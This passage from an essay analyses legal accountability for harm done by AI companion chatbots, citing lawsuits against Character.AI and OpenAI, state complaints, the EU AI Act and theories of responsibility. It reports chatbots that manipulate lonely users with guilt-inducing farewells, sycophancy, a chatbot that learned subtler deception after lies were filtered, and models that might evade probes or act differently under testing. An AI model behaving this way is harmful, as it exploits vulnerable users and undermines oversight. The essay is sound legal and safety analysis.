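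This calculation assumes that the company knows the risk. Suppose its researchers think there is a 50% chance that the replies harm one user in 10,000 and a 50% chance that they harm nobody. Then the probability that anyone is harmed can't rise above 50%, however many users there are. Having more users makes it more likely that dangerous replies will harm someone, but it doesn't show whether the replies are dangerous.

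If the company knows the risk, it seems to be a knowing wrongdoer under a literal reading of the Model Penal Code. The company is practically certain that its conduct will hurt someone, and the test does not require it to know the victim's name. A bomber who destroys a full aircraft kills knowingly even if he doesn't know the passengers' names.

Lawyers generally resist this conclusion. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons points out that a firm building skyscrapers may be nearly certain that some workers will die over the years, yet we don't say that it knowingly kills them. The American Law Institute suggests a similar limit in its restatement of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, where near-certainty should count as intent only if the likely victim is a particular person or belongs to a small group in a limited area. Under that limit, near-certainty of harming some of a million users scattered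 around the world would not count as intent.

The low risk to each person can't be the whole reason. If a man hides a device that will kill one random person in a stadium of 10,000, each person's risk is 0.01%, the same as for the chatbot's users. But few people would deny that he knowingly kills someone. A better explanation is that builders, hospitals and car makers also do a great deal of good, and we don't want to treat them as knowing killers for activities that society accepts.

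Courts can take that good into account when judging recklessness or negligence, because both apply only to unreasonable risks. The result then depends largely on whether the court considers the whole companion app or only the guilt reply. The app may comfort many people, so a risk of one in 10,000 might be acceptable. The guilt reply gives users almost no benefit, and the company could easily replace it with "Goodnight, sleep well", so even a small risk is hard to justify.

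Ford's Pinto, a car with a vulnerable fuel tank, shows how differently such cases can end. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over one crash. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford over another, after evidence that the company had learned of the danger from crash tests and had not made inexpensive changes. The Indiana prosecutors had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the California plaintiff faced.

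Knowledge about a million users also doesn't show which of them were hurt. Suppose 300 of them would have had a serious crisis without guilt-inducing replies, and 400 have one after the company introduces them. The company has caused about 100 crises, but without other evidence, the chance that it caused any given one is only 25%. A civil plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 400 could lose. A state suing on behalf of the public can sometimes avoid this problem because it may not have to prove what happened to each user.

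### Character.AI

The chatbot cases have so far mostly produced allegations, preliminary rulings and settlements. The first major ruling came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google. According to Futurism, she argues that they recklessly released the app to the public, including teenagers. Garcia also alleges that Google, where the founders had worked on similar technology, was aware of the risks.

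In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. This matters because some product liability claims can succeed without proof that anyone knew about the defect.

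Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. According to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025), she found that none of the alleged conduct was outrageous enough. So she did not dismiss the claim because the companies lacked knowledge, nor did she find that they had it. At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. Law professor Eric Goldman warned in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that interim victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

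The plaintiffs' law firm Morgan & Morgan reports in *AI Chatbot Lawsuits* that Character.AI and Google settled the first group of family lawsuits in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. The settlement does not establish what either company knew. Kentucky and Pennsylvania have since sued Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the Kentucky complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer protection laws.

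### The private suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), in a later case, quotes their account of his conversations with ChatGPT. He wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

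The parents' claims are about OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, even though a reader may feel that ChatGPT knew what it was doing. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software, which scans conversations for dangerous content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and that the company did not intervene. If this is true, OpenAI's systems had information about Adam in particular while there was still time to help him, which comes close to the company knowing about his case.

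OpenAI's knowledge in the legal sense would then depend on whether an employee saw the flags. If nobody did, the parents could argue that a company that builds software to detect suicidal users should know what the software detects. The flags would also show that the information existed somewhere in the product, but not that the language model had it when writing its replies, since moderation software can run separately from the model.

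In October 2025 the family changed its accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, alleging that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules for conversations about suicide. Weakening the rules on purpose wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone at OpenAI intended a death or was practically certain of one. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safety measures.

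Many later plaintiffs make similar claims about OpenAI's decisions before it released GPT-4o, the model Adam used. According to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, most allege that the company knowingly released it too early in May 2024, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to beat Google to market.

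These two allegations support different grades of fault. A warning about sycophancy would be evidence that OpenAI was aware of that danger. Cutting the tests short would, if anything, make it less likely that the company had learned what the model would do to users. That allegation fits recklessness better, or wilful blindness if the aim was to avoid seeing bad results.

By June 2026, OpenAI faced more than 20 lawsuits, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Judges in California have grouped many of the state cases into one coordinated proceeding. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represent some of the families, describes the death of another user, Amaurie, as a foreseeable consequence of releasing poorly tested products to large numbers of people. The test for foreseeability is what a reasonable company could have predicted, so the family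 need not prove that anyone at OpenAI actually predicted the death.

Two groups of shooting cases show why it matters whether a company knew about a particular user. In one, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defence that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

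That defence is harder to make about the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI has said it banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content and considered telling the police, but decided the case did not meet its threshold. Employees therefore knew something about this user months before the attack, but not necessarily that an attack was coming. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm representing victims, filed seven suits in April, with claims including negligence and aiding and abetting. Aiding and abetting generally requires actual knowledge of the wrong, so what those employees understood could decide that claim.

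### What the states allege

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The complaint also names Altman as a defendant, and its ten counts require or allege quite different mental states.

| Claim | What Florida says about OpenAI's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Unfair, unconscionable or deceptive business practices | OpenAI acted "willfully", meaning that it knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive |
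| Negligence | It failed to take appropriate care, and the harm was foreseeable |
| Gross negligence | It was aware, or should have been aware, of a great danger and consciously disregarded it |
| Defective design and failure to warn | These are strict liability claims, so intent is not required, but Florida also alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known of the harms |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | It knew, or should have known, that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers |
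| Public nuisance | It knew, or should have known, that the design would create one |

Under the Florida statute, a company can commit a "willful" violation without intending to deceive anyone. Constructive knowledge, meaning that the company should have known better, is enough for a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. If Florida wins on this count, journalists could truthfully write that OpenAI wilfully deceived its users, which in everyday English means deliberately, even if the court had found only constructive knowledge. For fraud, Florida courts normally require that the speaker knew the statement was false, so "should have known" may not be enough for that count.

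Florida's evidence of actual knowledge varies in strength. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 might produce harmful content, such as advice on committing crimes, when given unsafe input. That is good evidence that OpenAI knew in general that GPT-4 could give crime advice, but weak evidence that it knew lonely users might become dependent. Florida also quotes Altman's remarks that AI could end the world, which are even weaker evidence of knowledge about chatbots that flatter people or make it hard for them to leave.

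The account of GPT-4o's release is more relevant. Florida alleges that safety staff asked for more time to study how the model might harm users, and that Altman personally overruled them. If a court accepts this, it could conclude that he knowingly took a risk, which is the core of recklessness. It would still have to decide whether the harms the staff worried about included the ones users suffered.

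The complaint also relies on OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI published this on 29 April 2025, about a days-old update that it had to withdraw. Adam Raine had died on 11 April. The admission can show what OpenAI knew from the end of April, but it can't directly show what the company knew about the version he used.

Florida's case doesn't depend on what ChatGPT knew. No count is against the chatbot, although the state's lawyers sometimes write about it as if it were a culprit. They allege, for instance, that it "aided and abetted" murders, a phrase that would normally imply knowledge if used of a person. Elsewhere the same lawyers criticise OpenAI for a design that "mimics" human empathy and leads users to think of a machine as a friend.

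OpenAI's lawyers moved the case to federal court, but a judge there returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. The main accusation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite whistleblowers as evidence that the company should be aware of the dangers. They also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that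 OpenAI was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

This last step is the most open to challenge. Training for approval can produce sycophancy without anyone intending it, and some sycophantic agreement appears even without such training, so the behaviour alone can't show that OpenAI aimed to make users dependent. Internal documents could reveal that aim, for example by recording that managers chose a sycophantic version because users came back to it more often.

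Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quotes the states as calling OpenAI's conduct both "willful" and "reckless", which would be different grades of fault in the Model Penal Code. The states also call the harms foreseeable, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and works with outside experts. All the alleged incidents may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers, though the states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Texas filed its own suit in October, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas calls the chatbot addictive to children.

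Companies will find it harder to plead ignorance about more recent harms. In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of states wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Replika and Chai AI, with concerns about sycophantic chatbots. A company that received the letter and did not investigate would struggle to say later that it had no reason to think about the risk, even though the letter doesn't prove that the concerns were right.

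### A verdict on social media

The closest thing to a finding about knowledge comes from a case about recommender systems. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood, and awarded $6 million. The jurors found that the companies had been negligent and had failed to warn of dangers they knew or should have known about. That standard alone does not establish whether anyone at either company actually knew of the dangers.

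But half the award was punitive damages. In California, a jury can award these only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed or approved the misconduct. The punitive award therefore reflects a judgment about people in senior positions, and nobody had to establish what the recommendation algorithms represented about the young woman. The plaintiff's evidence included internal company documents and testimony from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whom the jurors did not find credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*.

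In the same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended another trial over teenagers' use of social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Like the Character.AI settlement, this one is not a finding. The verdicts may encourage people who sue chatbot companies, but those plaintiffs will need evidence about different products and executives.

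### Rules that need no intent

Some rules depend on what a product does, so a company can break them without meaning to hurt anyone. Strict product liability is one example. Another is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban with the same "objective, or the effect" wording covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities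 due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator need not prove that the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. According to the Act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the significant harm either. But the word "purposefully" seems to require a purpose for manipulative techniques, and it is unclear whose purpose that would be if the technique came from training. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the ban broadly, so that it can cover a system that has learned manipulative techniques nobody intended it to use. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's courts will ultimately decide what the ban covers.

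If a user loses an hour's sleep because of one guilt reply, that would probably not count as significant harm. Months of such replies might count if they left her exhausted and unable to spend an evening alone. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would be harder for her to invoke because it does not list loneliness, although a lonely user who was also very old or poor might qualify. To prove a case under either ban, a regulator would need evidence of how the replies change users' behaviour and what harm follows. It could gather much of this evidence by comparing users who receive the guilt reply with users who receive a plain goodbye, without examining the model's internal activity.

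## Should accountability depend on what the system knows?

Courts ask what people and companies knew, partly because nobody can sue a chatbot. This approach may be a stopgap until researchers can establish what a chatbot knows, or it may be right whatever the chatbot knows. Which is true depends on what makes anyone responsible for a harm.

### Could the chatbot itself be responsible?

As Andreas Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004), people are usually considered responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen otherwise. A nurse who gives the wrong drug lacks knowledge if someone swapped the labels, and lacks control if someone jogged her arm. But ignorance doesn't excuse a nurse who never reads labels, because her ignorance is her own fault.

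If researchers found that a companion chatbot represents the harm its guilt-tripping reply will do to a particular user, the chatbot would meet much of the knowledge condition. They could then test whether it had control by altering that representation. If strengthening it made guilt-tripping replies rarer, the chatbot's conduct would respond to the information, which is at least a modest kind of control. If altering it changed nothing, the chatbot would represent the harm but seem unable to use that information to avoid it.

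It would be strange to hold a chatbot responsible even if it met both conditions. On Matthias's account, holding someone responsible means expecting them to explain their intentions and beliefs, or treating them as a proper target of attitudes such as resentment. But the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained justified its harmful advice with whatever reasons made it look good. Punishment doesn't suit a chatbot either. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that punishment makes sense only for something we can blame and sanction in a morally meaningful way, and that AI systems don't qualify. A company that retrains or deletes its chatbot is repairing or withdrawing a product rather than punishing the chatbot.

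A four-year-old may know that pinching hurts his sister, and may be able to stop, but nobody expects him to pay the doctor's bill. Some lawyers would make an AI system itself liable, by making it a legal person that must carry insurance. Victims could then recover money without having to find a culprit. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, report the main objection, which is that such a "person" would own only what its makers gave it and could shield them from claims. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), notes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but they acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. An AI system with legal personhood would still need such people behind it.

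### When nobody chose the conduct

Matthias worried that sometimes no human meets the two conditions either. He gave the example of a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. The mistake isn't an ordinary defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

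If the guilt reply came from training, it seems to fall into this gap, because no engineer wrote it and perhaps no manager wanted it. But people at the company chose the reward, decided how to test the trained system and released it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling risky lifts without adequate warning, but he treats this as a separate point. For a companion app it is the main point, because the company decides to release a system that often sends such replies.

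Matthias also dismisses statistical predictions. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, he says, doesn't rule out errors. That is true, but a company can make a responsible decision without a guarantee. If it knows that a third of farewells receive a manipulative reply, it knows enough to change the reward.

His argument is also stronger for machines that keep learning while people use them. A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed between updates, so the company can test the same network its users will talk to. But months of notes about a user can lead that network to behave in ways a short test won't reveal.

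Santoni de Sio (2021) replies to Matthias that there are several responsibility gaps, and proposes to close them by designing systems for meaningful human control. Separating the problems does help, because a user who lost sleep may want compensation, an explanation, or someone to blame. Strict liability can provide compensation even if nobody is at fault, but not an explanation, and if the harm was unforeseeable, there may be nobody to blame.

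Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling large companies such as Google and Apple.

### Risky agents without intentions

If people should answer for the chatbot, the law needs a standard to hold them to. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the view that current AI programs don't have intentions as people do. If liability required intent, a company could escape it by giving a person's job to a program. Ayres and Balkin propose that the law presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and that it hold the people behind the program to objective standards. The usual standard would be what a reasonable developer would have done, whatever the actual developer intended.

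Their best argument is that the law requires a guilty state of mind largely to protect liberty. If any honest mistake about a politician could ruin a journalist, journalists would publish less. A program has no liberty to protect, and lawsuits can't frighten it into silence. Similarly, we wouldn't want courts to examine every text in which a clingy friend writes "I suppose I'll just sit here on my own", but a companion app that sends the same words to thousands of people has no such claim to be left alone.

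Although the program can't fear lawsuits, the company that makes it can, and it might stop offering companions to lonely people, including those the companions comfort. Ayres and Balkin consider a related objection about defamation, and answer that the law doesn't excuse a malicious lie because readers wanted to hear it. That answer is weaker for companionship, which people can have good reasons to want. Still, a court can consider the comfort when it decides what was reasonable, so the objection is a reason to apply the standard carefully rather than go back to asking about intent.

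Gervais and Nay call the view that AI systems have no intentions "metaphysical denial". Courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds, so they think it is the wrong question to ask whether an AI system "really" has intentions. They argue that if a developer deliberately designs a chatbot to maximise engagement or simulate concern, the law may treat its influence on users as intentional. Attributing intent to the system matters less than it seems to, because the user's claim is still against people and companies. The same is true on the view of Ayres and Balkin, who would also attribute intentions to programs where necessary.

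### Reading fault from the system

Mukherjee and Chang propose a legal fiction in which some of a system's features stand in for a state of mind, so that a court can trace harm back to the people who shaped the system. The system's goals stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safeguards for care. A goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" might be evidence of recklessness or negligence, but not of a purpose to hurt anyone. If the system had logged a way of talking as likely to cause distress, the developer could not claim that the distress was unforeseeable.

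For care, they use a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. A company is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a million users each face a one in 10,000 risk of a harm valued at $20,000. The expected loss is 100 harms at $20,000 each, or $2 million. If replacing the guilt replies costs $200,000 in engineering, the company is careless not to do it. But suppose the company would also lose $3 million in revenue from users who stay because of those replies. If that revenue counts as part of the burden, the burden exceeds the expected loss, and the company is not careless under the formula. A court would have to decide whether to give any weight to money earned by making people feel guilty.

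The proposal's main advantage is that a court doesn't have to decide what a chatbot believes. It can instead examine reward functions, training data and risk scores, which exist as files that a plaintiff can demand. The files can also protect a careful developer, for instance if a user went to great lengths to get round solid safeguards.

However, a reward function may not show what the model learned to pursue, as with the program that ran past its coin. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that some new behaviour may be hard to trace to any design choice. Their account of foresight may also be too broad. They suggest that developers who train a model on text about a known risk can't later plead ignorance of it. But language models are trained on text about nearly every known risk, so their developers would be responsible for knowing about nearly all of them. Mukherjee and Chang leave it to the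 courts to set limits.

### Measuring intentionality before release

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want to act before anyone is hurt. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores a system's behaviour from 0 to 4 for purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without being asked), commitment over time, and coherence. The overall score is the average:

score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

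An average score below 1 puts the system at level 0, and 3.6 or more puts it at level 4, the highest. Suppose an AI companion that steadily tries to prolong chats scores 3 for purpose, 1 for foresight, 1 for volition, 3 for commitment and 2 for coherence. Its average is 2.0, which puts it at level 2. Supervision should become stricter as the level rises.

Their best argument is that developers choose how much a system remembers, how far ahead it plans and what it can do unasked. A company that gives its companion a long memory and lets it message users first has decided to make it more like an agent, and should accept the extra supervision this requires.

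But a low score doesn't mean a system is safe. The program with two replies would score close to zero and would still learn to send the guilt reply 90% of the time. Chiappetta and Mahari also suggest that developers could limit how far a system plans in order "to reduce foresight". That might stop a companion from planning ways to make its user dependent, but it might also stop the companion from noticing that she has to be up at five. Foresight can serve either care or manipulation, and averaging it with the other scores hides which one it serves. Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as a proposal that nobody has yet validated, and warn that systems might behave differently when tested.

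### Control after release

Voinea and colleagues set a simpler moral standard, under which a company is responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to reduce the risk. Nobody at the company has to intend the harm or foresee exactly whom it will affect.

Voinea and colleagues reach this conclusion by comparing chatbots with novels and video games. Once a novel is published, its author can neither watch people read it nor change their copies. Game companies can watch for patterns of abuse and change the rules. Chatbot companies can also do this for individual conversations, and some have. When Replika's chatbots sexually harassed users, the company updated them to reduce erotic role-play. A company that can make such a change can't treat a chatbot's conduct as outside its control. Voinea and colleagues add that the company may have to withdraw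 the product if serious harm keeps recurring despite real efforts to prevent it.

Control over a system after release has limits. Voinea and colleagues note that automatic monitoring often misses sarcasm and context, so "haha, I'm fine" could pass unnoticed. Monitoring also means that a company, or its software, reads people's most private conversations. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't monitor or update the copies that other people run. In that case, most of the responsibility for foreseeable harm has to fall on the developer, for deciding to publish, and on whoever builds an app on the model.

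This proposal fits the goodnight example best, because it bases accountability only on what the company could foresee and change. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards would give it legal force.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cited cases of AI coaxing children into self-harm, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

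The law changes less than this suggests. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had won with this defence, but it describes an attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a man travelling to his grandmother's funeral that he could claim a discount after the flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

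Business groups feared that AB 316 would also exclude evidence about what caused a harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it. The final text expressly allows such evidence and lets defendants argue that someone else was partly at fault. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), which sponsored the bill, told the governor that the bill only clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be.

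So a companion chatbot company in California can't defend itself by blaming the chatbot, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the chatbot's behaviour, or blame the firm that supplied the underlying model. The argument about foreseeability has some force because learning systems can behave in ways that developers don't expect, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges. Whether it succeeds depends partly on what the company could have found out by examining its own system.

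### If the harm can be read inside the model

Responsibility for the chatbot's guilt-tripping reply should not depend on whether the chatbot knew the reply would hurt the user. But what the company should have done may depend on what its engineers could have learned by examining the model's internals.

Matthias's argument relied on the premise that neural networks are black boxes. He wrote that nobody can look at the information stored in one or see what information is missing from it. Probes have weakened the claim about stored information. If a reliable probe could detect the harm of a guilt-inducing reply before the user saw it, the company could have detected it too. The claim about missing information still largely holds, because a probe that finds nothing may have missed the signal. Internal evidence is therefore better at showing that a company could have discovered a danger than at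 showing that it could not have.

American product liability law already has a suitable rule, which Mukherjee and Chang point out: it treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. The standard for reasonable testing changes as methods improve. Nobody has yet shown that a probe can detect when a model predicts that its own reply will cause delayed harm, so it would be unfair to blame a company for not using one. Probes for simpler signals, such as distress in a user's message, are closer to practical use. A company that rents its model from another firm usually can't see the model's internal activity, so a duty to examine it would fall mainly on the supplier.

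In the goodnight example, counting the replies to test farewells would be enough, since anyone can foresee that making lonely people feel guilty at bedtime may hurt some of them. Probes would be more useful for harms that ordinary tests miss, such as those of the chatbot that targeted only 2% of users. A probe running on real conversations might have detected this targeting.

Even a good probe would raise many false alarms. Suppose an app handles a million farewells a night and 1% of its replies are harmful. A probe that catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 9,000 harmful replies and 49,500 harmless ones. Only about 15% of the flags would be correct, so a single flag would not show that the company should have known about harm to that user. But if staff read 200 flagged replies, they would find about 30 harmful ones, and the company could then hardly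 call the problem unforeseeable.

### Different faults need different repairs

What a model represents also matters for repairing it, whoever is to blame, because a remedy for one fault may do nothing for another.

| What researchers find | A sensible repair |
|---|---|
| The model has no information that such replies hurt people | Train it on examples that show the harm |
| It has general knowledge of the harm, but the knowledge plays no part in this chat | Have it consider the effect on the user before it replies |
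| It registers the harm, but the tendency to prolong the chat outweighs this | Change the reward, so that keeping her no longer pays |
| It uses the information to make the guilt reply more effective | Change the reward, and limit what it can use about her weaknesses until it is safe |

Teaching a model more about loneliness would help in the first case but could be harmful in the last, because the model would get better at timing its guilt replies. A company that doesn't know which fault it has could make things worse while trying to help. In an emergency, it can filter out guilt replies whatever their cause, but a filter catches only conduct that someone has anticipated. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, screening out lies left the chatbot free to learn subtler ways of putting users off.

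If a company penalises the model in training whenever the probe detects harm, the model could learn to avoid harmful replies, or it could learn only to represent them in a way that the probe misses. The company would be wise to keep at least one probe out of training to check whether the penalty worked.

### Would companies stop looking?

If what engineers find inside a model can be used against their employer, the employer has a reason not to let them look. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its companion seriously harms users. Looking would cost $1 million, and repairing the fault, if there is one, another $4 million. The expected cost of looking is then:

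$1 million + 0.3 × $4 million = $2.2 million

If the law punishes only what a company actually knew, a company that doesn't look pays nothing. If the law also makes it pay $20 million for harm that reasonable testing would have revealed, not looking has an expected cost of 0.3 × $20 million = $6 million, and looking is cheaper. This assumes that victims always sue and win. If the company expects to pay in fewer than about 37% of the cases where there is a fault (2.2 / 6), not looking is still cheaper.

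Gervais and Nay propose that when a company declines to test an opaque system in a high-risk setting, although practicable tests exist, courts may infer that it was aware of the risk. This inference is fair for a company that avoids testing because it fears the result, but less fair for a small firm that never thought of testing. If courts instead treated both companies as knowing what reasonable tests would have shown, they would not have to guess at motives.

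They also could not excuse themselves by pointing out that nobody else in the industry tests for such harm. Mukherjee and Chang cite *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that had no working radios to receive storm warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

The law can also reward companies that look for harm. Mukherjee and Chang would let a developer use records of careful testing as evidence in its defence. That protection should depend on how the company responded to what it found. A company that found signs of harm, fixed the model and checked the result should be better off in court than one that never looked. If a company found signs of harm and kept sending guilt-inducing replies because they were profitable, its records should count against it.
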